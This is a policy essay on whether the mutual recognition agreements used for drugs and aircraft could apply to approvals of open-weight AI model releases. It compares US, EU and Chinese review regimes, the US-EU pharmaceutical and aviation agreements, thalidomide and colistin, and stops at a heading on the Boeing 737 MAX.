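# Open-weight AI releases and the limits of mutual recognition on the drug and aircraft model

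## What mutual recognition is, and what it would mean for AI releases

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which authorities accept certain of each other's findings or decisions in place of their own. Such agreements save drug regulators from inspecting the same factory twice and aviation authorities from certifying the same aircraft design from scratch. Governments that have begun to review advanced AI models face similar duplication. The older agreements are an obvious precedent, but they fit poorly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, because anyone anywhere can then download and run the model.

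Suppose country A's medicines regulator approves a new heart drug, and country B's regulator refuses it after reading the same trial. Pharmacies in B then may not sell the drug, and customs officers can seize shipments. Some patients will bring tablets home from A or order them by post, but the refusal keeps the drug from most of B's population.

Suppose next that A certifies an airliner that B considers unsafe. B can refuse to register the aircraft for its own airlines and can bar foreign operators from flying it in B's airspace. Because airliners are not smuggled, the refusal is almost completely effective inside B, though B's citizens may board the same aircraft elsewhere.

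If the product is a file of model weights instead of an airliner, A's authority might let the developer publish it while B's authority objects. Once the developer uploads the file from A, people in B have copies within hours, as do people in countries that never considered the release. B can forbid its companies to host the model and press websites to remove the file, but it cannot stop someone in A or a third country from using the model against targets in B.

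### The terms

Open weights are a model's trained numerical parameters, which the developer has published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) distinguishes them from traditional open source, which also includes the materials outsiders need to study and rebuild the system. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, but its weights stay on servers the provider controls, so the provider can turn away a customer, watch for misuse and switch the model off.

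A release approval is an official decision that a developer may make a model available, which for open weights means permission to publish the files. Under reliance, a country uses a foreign authority's work as evidence but still makes the final decision itself, so it commits to less than it would under mutual recognition.

B's import gate is its legal and practical power to keep out a product that another country has approved. B may also have a domestic gate, which controls who inside the country may host, sell, buy or use a model whose weights are already public. With open weights, B can lose its import gate and still keep much of its domestic gate, which seldom happens with drugs. The recurring worry in this subject is lenient approval, where one authority approves something that a stricter authority would have refused.

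### Three things an agreement can recognise

Under a mutual recognition agreement, a country can accept another's test or inspection results, its decisions to admit products, or its whole regulatory system. These are very different commitments, and people who talk about "mutual recognition for AI" often don't say which one they mean.

A laboratory in A might measure how much a model helps an unskilled attacker break into a network. If B has agreed to accept the result, B does not need to repeat the test but can still decide that the model helps too much. Under mere reliance, B would not have to accept even the measurement.

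If regulator B accepts regulator A's decision, A's approval counts as B's own. B then relies on A's measurements and also adopts A's judgement of how much risk is tolerable, which is as much political as technical.

Recognition of a whole system goes further. B examines A's laws, laboratories and enforcement once, finds them equivalent to its own, and afterwards accepts the products A approves without reviewing each one. This assumes that the two systems are similar. Kulothungan and Gupta (2025) compared the main jurisdictions in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* and found little similarity. The United States uses voluntary frameworks and the European Union has mandatory rules, while approaches in Asia range from strict state guidelines in China to collaborative arrangements in Japan and South Korea.

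If country B recognises country A's approval of an open-weight model, this can change only how B controls the model domestically, for instance by allowing B's cloud companies to host it without a second review. The files reach B either way. Agreements on the drug and aircraft pattern oblige countries to honour each other's approvals. If B feared a particular model, it would want A to honour its refusal and keep the weights unpublished, which nothing in these agreements obliges A to do.

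### Five questions for reading an agreement

Whether a country can safely accept a foreign approval depends on what it can still do if the approval turns out to be a mistake. A country can assess this for any product by asking five questions.

1. Can the country stop entry? For drugs and aircraft the answer is mostly yes. For a hosted model B can order the provider to block users in B, and a provider with business there has reason to comply. For open weights B faces a file that any server can carry. Possession is not the same as use, however. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which leaves a government some hold over large operators.

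2. Can it identify the item? A medicine has a batch number and an aircraft has a registration. Anyone can rename a weight file, train it further and publish the result as a new model. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese company Rakuten launched in March 2026 as the country's largest model, with part of the money coming from a government programme, turned out to rest on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* traces the discovery to the model's configuration files. Had some country refused DeepSeek V3, its officials would have had to notice the ancestry and then decide whether the refusal extended to the descendant.

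3. Does the harm stay where the item was admitted? A bad drug mostly injures the patients of the country that let it in. Cross-border harm, which people in one country suffer from a product admitted or used in another, is the exception for medicines and could easily be the rule for software. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The attackers did not need any of those countries to have admitted the model. The count does not settle the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Some of the same attacks might have gone ahead without DeepSeek.

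4. Can the item be withdrawn later? Regulators recall drugs and ground aircraft, and a provider can shut down a hosted model in an afternoon. Once developers publish weights they lose control of them, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, puts it. A developer can put out a corrected version, but nobody has to delete the old one. Khawam does think that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

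5. Can others learn from early use before they are exposed? A cautious regulator can let A's patients take a new drug for a year and read the safety reports. Publication of weights exposes all countries on the same day, so none of them gets to go second. A developer can restore part of the delay by holding the weights back for a while. The Chinese company Z.AI did something of the sort with its GLM-5.3 model, and Ding and Anderson report that it carried out security reviews and warned organisations of weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August.

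The ability to withdraw an item probably matters most. A country that can reverse an admission can trust an authority that is sometimes wrong, and can keep doing so after the first bad case. If reversal is impossible, the approval has to be right the first time, for every country at once.

### Who has proposed it for AI

Few people have proposed mutual recognition for AI, and the closest proposals deal with something other than permission to publish weights.

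Howell and Ifayemi mention mutual recognition in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. They distinguish the alignment of policies from the alignment of institutions, and suggest that a high degree of institutional alignment could allow "mutual recognition of each other's functions", but they do not develop the idea. The paper compares what developers should record about their models under eight policy frameworks, and recommends common thresholds for which models need extra safeguards and a common form for the documents. Under an agreement along these lines, one authority would accept paperwork, and perhaps evaluations, prepared to another's standard. Howell and Ifayemi identify experts' lack of agreement so far on how to manage the risks as the main obstacle, and they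 warn against harmonising down to the lowest common denominator.

European law already contains a narrow version of mutual recognition. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, assessment bodies in a country that has concluded an agreement with the Union may do the work of the Union's notified bodies, the independent assessors that check certain high-risk AI systems. The Union would recognise an assessor and its findings about a system such as a medical or biometric tool. The article does not cover the publication of a general-purpose model. Trager and colleagues have proposed an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions, which comes closest to recognising a regulatory system.

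Governments have also tested models together without a recognition agreement. Webster cites a joint American and British analysis of recent Chinese models' offensive cyber capabilities. Each government draws its own conclusion from a shared finding like this, so using it counts as reliance.

None of these schemes would make A's permission to publish weights count as B's.

### Official review of open releases in December 2026

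A more basic difficulty is that, as of early December 2026, no state appears to issue a release approval for open weights that another state could recognise. The United States, the European Union and China all have some form of official scrutiny, but each stops short of an approval at a different point.

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise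 any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for publishing or releasing a model. Even a hosted model that completes the process therefore receives a classified assessment but no formal permission that a foreign authority could accept.

Open-weight models apparently do not go through the process. At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told leading American AI companies that the government would not test their Chinese rivals' open-weight models under the new framework, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption also covers American companies' open models, Hess (2026) reported the next day in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked for the framework to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according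 to a single source in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*.

The framework itself was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, listed what outsiders could not establish about it. One item, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, bears directly on recognition because such a restriction would make even an exchange of test results harder. Conner's phrase "de facto" licensing is in tension with section 3(c), but a voluntary review can work like a licence when no large company dares to skip it. That reasoning would apply to hosted models. According to the reports from August, open-weight models face neither a formal licence nor an informal one.

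Congress had not changed this by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bills in preparation, including a reworked FRONTIER Act that would expand safety incident reporting and add some audit requirements. It also mentions the Leadership Now Project, a business group that wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

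The European Union imposes binding duties on providers but does not require them to get the European Commission's approval before release. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation duty, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, but this power works much better for hosted models than for files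 already in circulation.

China comes closest to approving releases. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and he infers from the steady releases that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable risks. But tolerating a release produces no document for a foreign authority to accept.

China may soon issue export licences for some open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of export controls. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and architecture of a model if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, if it has at least two trillion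 parameters, or if it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities. Foreign customers could keep using such a model over the internet without a licence, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would require one. The American review does roughly the opposite, covering closed models and exempting open weights.

The parameter threshold would affect Chinese models before the compute threshold did. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold, and counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters.

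Whether publishing weights would count as an export is unsettled. The controls exclude technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing, but this leaves unclear what a developer must do before first publishing it. Akin says an "automatic authorization" may be available for open-sourcing. The state-run newspaper Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes the effect as "immediate approval upon filing". Exporters of the listed technologies already have to register beforehand, as of 16 October. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) cautions that this registration is separate from licensing and that the promised exemptions have no effect until the ministries issue final rules. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*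 (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, China could become the first large state to officially approve the publication of specific weights. That approval would be a poor basis for mutual recognition. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting Chinese intellectual property, and a licence granted automatically on filing gives a foreign authority no finding about how the model could harm people elsewhere.

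The draft seems to have affected releases anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models after the proposal, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, though a company may also have commercial reasons to withhold weights. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. If those rules include a safety test, its results would be more useful to other governments than the export licence would.

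## How drug agreements share inspections and keep the decision to admit a medicine

Since November 2017 the United States and the European Union have relied on each other's inspections of drug factories, but neither has to admit a medicine that the other has admitted. Their agreement covers good manufacturing practice (GMP), the controls a factory runs on its ingredients, equipment, records and laboratories so that every batch has the right identity, strength and purity. An inspector can establish that a factory makes a tablet properly, but regulators judge separately whether the tablet does patients more good than harm when they decide on a marketing authorisation, the licence to sell it.

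### The 1998 annex

The two sides came to the first negotiations with different aims. Holston (1998), a deputy commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, told a committee of Congress in *Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* that the European Community's long-term goal was for products approved under European rules to enter partner countries without further scrutiny. The FDA wanted help inspecting foreign factories. It had inspected 390 foreign firms in 1997 and lacked the staff to inspect them as often as it thought best. The FDA prevailed, and the drug annex covered inspections but not the review and approval of applications.

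The annex was part of a wider trade treaty, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States, which also covered telecommunications equipment, electrical safety, recreational boats and medical devices. Under Article 4, the treaty does not mean that either side accepts the other's standards, so an American inspector checking a factory for Europe applies European requirements. Article 15 preserves each regulator's power to act against a product it finds dangerous, including by "withdrawing the products from the market, prohibiting their placement on the market" or imposing "a prohibition on imports". The regulator must give its reasons within fifteen days of acting, but it does not need anyone's consent. A side that loses market access cannot force the other to admit the product, but it can ask for consultations and, if they fail, terminate the treaty.

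Under Article 19, the United States does not have to accept a third country's test results just because Europe does. Without that article, every member could have had to accept results from any other member's most lenient partner.

The drug annex never fully came into operation. It gave the regulators three years to judge whether their counterparts' systems were equivalent. Nearly three months in, GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the FDA had no comprehensive plan for doing so. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Expects To Finish Several EU GMP Equivalency Determinations in 3 Years*, reporting from the hearing where Holston spoke, said the FDA expected to finish assessing only two or three countries in that time. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) identifies two main obstacles. The sides disagreed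 about how to protect trade secrets in inspection reports, and the FDA doubted that every national authority in the Union was competent. That doubt became more pressing when ten countries joined in 2004. The annex was not replaced until 2017.

### How an authority earns recognition

The new annex in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) applies under Article 3 to "pharmaceutical inspections of manufacturing facilities carried out in the territory of a Party". Authorities are recognized individually, by name. Each must have the legal power to inspect and the tools to act on what its inspectors find. It must also manage conflicts of interest, evaluate risks, oversee the factories in its territory, use sufficient resources, and employ inspectors who can spot practices that may harm patients. Its procedures need not be identical to those of the authority assessing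 it.

FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) explains that the FDA had to assess 28 national authorities because each EU country has some discretion in carrying out Union law. The EU had to assess only one American agency. For each authority, FDA staff first watched the EU audit it against 78 indicators, and the audit included following its inspectors through a factory. The authority then sent the FDA the audit report, four inspection reports, training files, its answers on conflicts of interest and a list of the factories it oversees. The FDA had 70 days from receiving the translations to decide whether to recognise the authority. A recognised authority must undergo another audit every five or six years, and the FDA may observe it.

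The FDA accepts some member states' inspections only for certain products. It accepts Malta's inspections of human medicines, except at plants making sterile drugs, biological products or highly potent ones. It accepts Slovakia's only for chemically synthesised active ingredients that go into drugs taken by mouth and come from a factory dedicated to a single product, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The annex would have lapsed on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had received complete files from every member state and not finished its assessments. Slovakia was the last to gain recognition, on 11 July. The deadline may help explain why Slovakia's recognition was so narrow, but the FDA could at least limit it to the work it trusted.

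### What each side accepts

Under Article 8, each side must accept a recognised authority's official inspection documents for factories in that authority's territory. The annex defines acceptance as relying on "the factual findings" in the document. Each side still decides how to act on those findings, and the FDA confirms that neither has to copy the other's enforcement. The legal consequences can differ a good deal. If a European authority issues a statement of non-compliance, the factory's products can no longer go on sale in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter about the same factory is advisory.

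The EU has also waived repeat testing of medicines imported from the United States. Its law makes a "qualified person" at the importing company responsible for testing each batch on arrival. For human medicines made in the United States, this duty ended on 11 July 2019, provided the tests have already been done there and the manufacturer supplies a signed certificate for the batch. The same waiver for veterinary medicines began on 29 May 2026, according to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) updated in June. The certificate must show that the batch meets the terms of the European marketing authorisation, so a product without that authorisation cannot use the waiver.

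The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, advanced therapies such as gene treatments, and veterinary vaccines and similar immunological products, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*. Human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines may be added later. The annex set a deadline of July 2022 for considering them, but the pandemic delayed this, and by June 2026 the two sides had not agreed a new date.

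Regulators are more cautious about inspections tied to an application for approval. One regulator may ask the other to carry out such an inspection, and may do it itself if the other declines. An applicant in Europe submits the FDA's documents on its American factory as evidence. If they are missing, European inspectors will normally visit the factory before any approval, according to EMA's *Q&A on impact of EU-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement on marketing authorisation applications* (2025). Each regulator may choose whether to accept the other's inspections of factories in third countries. Since October 2025, European authorities have been able to use an FDA inspection in a country such as India and postpone their own, but only after reviewing the individual case.

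### What each side can still refuse

A regulator may decline an inspection report if it finds inconsistencies in it or if defective products turn up on the market, but it must explain why. It can also suspend its recognition of a whole authority. The other side can demand a discussion in the joint committee, but the suspension stands until the two sides agree to lift it or a fresh assessment succeeds. Article 18, the safeguard clause, recognises the importing country's right to protect health "at the level of protection it deems appropriate" and confirms that either side may inspect a factory in the other's territory. The annex describes such visits as exceptions and requires written notice, but not the other government's permission.

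TACD, a forum of American and European consumer organisations, warned in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that such agreements can move regulatory authority to foreign agencies or private bodies that importing countries' citizens cannot hold to account. The 2017 annex does move some fact-finding abroad, but the objection has little force when applied to the decision to admit a product, since each regulator keeps its own standard, can reject a finding and can send its own inspectors.

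Sharing inspections has saved the FDA a modest amount of work. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), written on the agency's behalf, reports that the FDA put off 157 inspections in the EU between November 2017 and December 2019 after reading its partners' reports. For the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 inspections by partners in the EU, Britain and Switzerland and 1,248 by the FDA itself, so partners did under 5 percent of the total. The FDA also used 69 partner inspections, the most so far, to assess factories named in pending applications. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported 198 partner inspections for the previous year, though the two annual figures may not count the same thing. It is harder to tell whether patients are safer. Abdoo cites a committee of the American National Academies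 that looked at such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on their successes or problems.

### Schemes that come closer to recognising approvals

Britain's International Recognition Procedure, in use since January 2024, covers the approval itself. A company that already has an authorisation from one of the trusted regulators (those of the United States, the EU and its members, Japan, Canada, Switzerland, Australia and Singapore) can submit that regulator's assessment to the British agency, the MHRA. The agency aims to decide within 60 days if the foreign approval is less than two years old and raises no special difficulty, and within 110 days otherwise. An ordinary national application can take up to 210 days. Despite its name, the procedure is reliance in the sense used here, because the MHRA reads the foreign assessment, carries out its own targeted review and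 may refuse if it finds the evidence too weak. A lenient approval in Australia would make a British approval quicker to obtain, but Britain would admit the medicine only if the MHRA made the same mistake.

The European Union goes much further among its own members. Under its mutual recognition procedure, one country assesses and authorises a medicine, and a company then asks other member states to recognise the authorisation. They have 90 days to decide. Under Article 29 of Directive 2001/83/EC, a member state may object only on grounds of a potential serious risk to public health, and it must give detailed reasons. If one objects, a committee of the national authorities has 60 days to reach agreement. If the committee fails, the EMA's scientific committee gives an opinion and the European Commission makes a decision that binds all the countries concerned, including the one that objected.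 For many new drugs, including most biotechnology products, the Union skips these steps and issues a single authorisation valid in every member state.

So a member state can be obliged to admit a medicine that its own experts would have refused. Governments accept this among neighbours that apply the same statute, share reports of side effects and answer to the same court. In an emergency, a member can still suspend a medicine on its own territory until the Union decides. The directive also does not affect national bans on contraceptives and abortion drugs, presumably because no scientific committee could have settled disagreements over them.

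The EU also recognises more of an outside country's work when that country's rules are closer to its own. Israel and the EU recognise official batch releases by each other's authorities, which the EU's agreement with the United States does not provide for. According to EMA, Israel first had to adopt the relevant European legislation and align its inspection procedures. I know of no two countries with separate drug laws that have agreed to treat each other's approvals of new medicines as binding.

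### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. By the usual count, the drug reached 46 countries. Many women took it for morning sickness. It disrupted the growth of limbs and organs in the womb and harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth.

William S. Merrell, a Cincinnati company, applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Under the law at the time, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, considered the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage on the drug, and she asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. Grünenthal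 withdrew the drug in West Germany that November. Merrell gave up its application the following March, so the FDA never had to formally refuse it.

West Germany had an estimated total of about 5,000 affected births in a population of some 55 million. At that rate the United States, with about 180 million people, would have had around 16,000. Britain is the fairer comparison, because doctors prescribed the drug there, while German pharmacies sold it without prescription for most of the period. Britain had perhaps 2,000 affected births in a population of 53 million, which would correspond to nearly 7,000 in the United States. The FDA counted 17. Survivors and some historians argue that it missed cases, but even if the true number was several times higher, the British rate suggests that Kelsey's delay prevented thousands.

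The 17 cases were also a failure of American controls on unapproved drugs. The law then let a company hand out an unapproved drug for "investigational" use without telling the FDA. Merrell distributed about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, and many of the doctors kept poor records or none. Other tablets came from abroad. Sherri Finkbine, an Arizona television presenter, took pills her husband had brought back from Europe, and in August 1962 she travelled to Sweden for an abortion. Congress tightened the rules on drug trials that October, but it could do little about drugs that travellers brought home.

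### Where the gate for medicines leaks

The first of the five questions set out earlier was whether a country can stop entry. For medicines it can, but not completely, because travellers and parcels can get past a refusal. The FDA generally does not stop a person from bringing in up to about three months' supply of an unapproved drug for a serious condition that has no effective treatment in the United States. Such imports grow only with the number of people who make the effort, since each new patient has to obtain more tablets.

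Identification, the second question, works well inside the licensed trade. Since 2019, most prescription packs in the EU have carried a unique code that a pharmacist checks before dispensing. When counterfeit Ozempic, a diabetes drug, turned up in American pharmacies in 2023, the FDA could publish the lot and serial numbers to look for. Outside the licensed trade, a label is weak evidence of what a product is. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified.

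A legal power to refuse is also of little use to a country that cannot test what arrives. Cough syrups containing toxic industrial solvents killed children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan in 2022 and 2023. The WHO linked the Gambian syrups to about 70 deaths and traced them to an Indian manufacturer, though the Indian authorities disputed the link. Officials in India had licensed the firm to make these syrups for export only, so a weakness in Indian supervision put children in The Gambia at much greater risk than children in India. The Gambia could legally refuse the syrups but had no laboratory of its own to test them. In the United States, the FDA was able to test more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products from 120 sites, and found none above the safety limit.

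Regulators can withdraw a medicine, but each withdrawal applies only in one country and only from that date. Canada kept thalidomide on sale until March 1962, about three months after West Germany and Britain had stopped, and Japan did not recall it until that September. After a recall, the remaining supply eventually runs out because patients take it or it expires, and making more requires a factory.

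Kelsey's case shows how one country can learn from another's early use of a drug. The letter that alarmed her appeared three years after the German launch and described patients in a country that had already admitted the drug. Americans benefited from harm that Germans and Britons suffered first. That is an uncomfortable way to run a safety system, and it depends on countries being able to admit a drug at different times. The 2017 annex makes warnings routine by requiring each side to keep an alert system for defects, recalls and counterfeits.

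Medicines do worst on the remaining question, whether harm stays in the country that admitted the product, because antibiotic use can breed resistant bacteria that spread abroad. Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections that resist almost everything else. Chinese farmers fed it to pigs to make them grow faster, a use of antibiotics that the EU had banned since 2006. In November 2015 researchers in China reported a gene that lets bacteria survive colistin and that bacteria can pass to one another. Within weeks Danish scientists found the same gene in stored samples from one patient and from five batches of imported poultry meat. European vets were also giving large quantities of colistin to sick animals, so Chinese feed was probably not the only cause. But the EU's ban had no effect on which bacteria bred on Chinese farms, and border checks cannot stop travellers from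 carrying the gene in.

Antibiotic resistance is the closest parallel in medicine to a published model file, because what crosses the border copies itself and does not need the original product. The parallel is imperfect because resistance usually makes bacteria less fit, so it can recede when the drug is no longer used. In 2017 China stopped the use of colistin as a growth promoter, a decision it had the authority to make itself. This reduced the share of samples from its pigs containing colistin-resistant *E. coli* from about a third to about one in twenty within roughly two years.

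## How aircraft agreements share certification and keep the power to ground

Aviation authorities accept more of each other's work than drug regulators do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept many of each other's design approvals without any review, and a 1944 treaty requires nearly every country to admit foreign aircraft that meet minimum international standards. Yet authorities on several continents grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of a crash in March 2019, while the FAA, which had certified the plane, was still defending it.

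### From design to flight

An airliner may need approvals from three authorities before it carries passengers. The first is the authority of the state of design, the country with jurisdiction over the company responsible for the design. For the 737 MAX 8 this was the FAA in the United States, which approved the type in March 2017. A type certificate confirms that a design, as set out in drawings and specifications, meets the safety standards. Boeing asked the FAA to amend the certificate that the 737 had held since 1967 rather than issue a new one, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed.

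Authorities in importing countries then decide whether to validate the design, which means examining the first authority's approval and issuing their own. EASA validated the MAX later the same month. Many smaller authorities have too few engineers for this work, so they accept an American or European certificate instead.

Finally, the country where an aeroplane is registered, known as the state of registry, issues its certificate of airworthiness. This confirms that the aeroplane matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. Ethiopia's authority, for example, issued the certificates for Ethiopian Airlines' MAX aircraft.

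Once an aircraft type is in service, authorities can issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect an aircraft, modify it or stop flying it. The authority in the state of design normally writes the directive and other authorities adopt it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. EASA adopted the order at once, although no airline in the EU flew aircraft with that kind of panel.

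### How far Article 33 limits refusal

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, is the basis of this system. Article 1 recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory", which on its own would let a country turn away any foreign aircraft. Article 33 limits that freedom by requiring a country to recognise the state of registry's certificate of airworthiness if the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" under the Convention. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* explains that without this rule, every country on a route could insist on certifying the aircraft and its pilots again.

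The duty covers individual aircraft that visit or fly over a country. It does not oblige country B to validate country A's type certificate or to register aircraft of that type. If an aircraft fell short of an international standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortfall, and under Article 40 the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission.

If a visiting aircraft meets the international minimum, Article 33 can override a safety regulator's judgement. In May 1979 a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people. The FAA grounded the type and barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European authorities soon decided that their own DC-10s could fly, and British Caledonian and other airlines sued the FAA. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled for the airlines, holding that the United States had to respect the judgement of the country of registry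 unless that country was failing to apply the international minimum.

That ruling is hard to reconcile with the 2019 bans on foreign MAX aircraft that their countries of registry still considered airworthy. A government could defend such a ban under Article 9, which lets a state temporarily close its airspace for public safety if the closure applies equally to aircraft of all foreign nationalities. Whether Article 9 covers a ban on a single model is unsettled, and no government seems to have challenged the MAX bans on that ground. In practice, Article 33 probably does more to restrain one country with a disputed safety concern than fifty countries responding to a second crash.

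### What the United States and the EU accept from each other

Article 33 leaves each authority free to repeat the full certification before it admits a type to its own register. To avoid this repetition, the United States and the EU made an agreement that took effect on 1 May 2011, according to European Sources Online. Under Article 4 of the FAA's *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's findings and approvals on the terms in the annexes. As in the drug treaty of 1998, each side keeps its own standards, so an FAA engineer checks an American design against European requirements and EASA accepts the engineer's findings.

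The engineer may work for the manufacturer. The FAA delegates much of its checking to designated company staff, and Article 4 gives their findings the same validity as the FAA's own. Trusting the FAA therefore includes trusting its supervision of Boeing.

FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out three routes for an approval:

- *Acceptance.* The importing authority treats the other's approval as sufficient and issues nothing of its own. This route covers minor design changes, repair designs, equipment that meets a published minimum standard, and most American replacement parts other than critical components.
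- *Streamlined validation.* The importing authority issues a certificate but does no technical work. It relies on the exporting authority's statement that the product complies, and has 15 working days for a design change or 20 for a type certificate.
- *Technical validation.* The importing authority may examine the design itself. Every new aircraft type takes this route, as do major changes that involve new technology, a new exemption or a subject on the importing authority's published list of safety concerns.

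Even in a technical validation, the importing authority examines only the subjects in a work plan it draws up. Its managers must approve any request to read a test report. One accepted reason is that the subject is linked to an earlier accident on a similar design. The exporting authority decides compliance on the importing authority's behalf for everything outside the plan.

The exporting authority also decides which route a design change takes. If the importing authority disagrees, it must still process the application as classified and raise its doubts in a later audit. So if the exporting authority underestimates a change's importance, the change can reach foreign airlines without any foreign engineer looking at it.

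Neither side gives up its power over aircraft already in service. Under the procedures, the state of registry keeps "sole authority for decisions on final actions". If EASA considers an American aircraft unsafe and the FAA disagrees, EASA should consult the FAA and weigh its written objections, but may then issue its own directive. Article 15 of the agreement lets either side take immediate safety measures and notify the other up to 15 days later, much as the 1998 drug treaty did. If consultations fail, either side can suspend acceptance of disputed findings on 30 days' notice or terminate the agreement on 60. Neither step cancels approvals already granted, so only a directive or an airspace ban grounds aircraft already in service.

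### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent agreements have extended acceptance, starting with low-risk work. On 23 September 2025 the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore signed an enhanced version of a 2007 arrangement. The FAA now accepts Singapore's approvals of minor aircraft modifications, all aircraft repairs and minor changes to equipment designs, according to the official notice reprinted in JDA Solutions' *FAA International Leader’s 1st step in reestablishing US’s Global Status*. Some other modifications go through a shorter validation. The FAA agreed after a joint review that included visits to Singaporean aerospace companies.

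The current version of the American and European procedures took effect in November 2023, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists an amendment in force since 10 June 2025. The amendment mainly changed the paperwork for prototype parts and for some modifications already fitted to imported aircraft.

A separate arrangement for small aircraft goes further. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, set out a simplified validation for gliders, balloons, light aeroplanes and small helicopters of conventional design, which excludes electric and hybrid aircraft. The agencies reissued the letter's annex on 25 February 2026. The importing authority now reads only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the noise and emissions data, unless the design raises a new issue. The agencies hope to drop most of this reading after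 two years and eventually to accept such aircraft automatically.

At their 2026 conference in Virginia, the two agencies also promised to streamline approvals of advanced technologies, share more operational data and hold regular reviews, as AVweb (2026) reported. These promises do not change the power to ground aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

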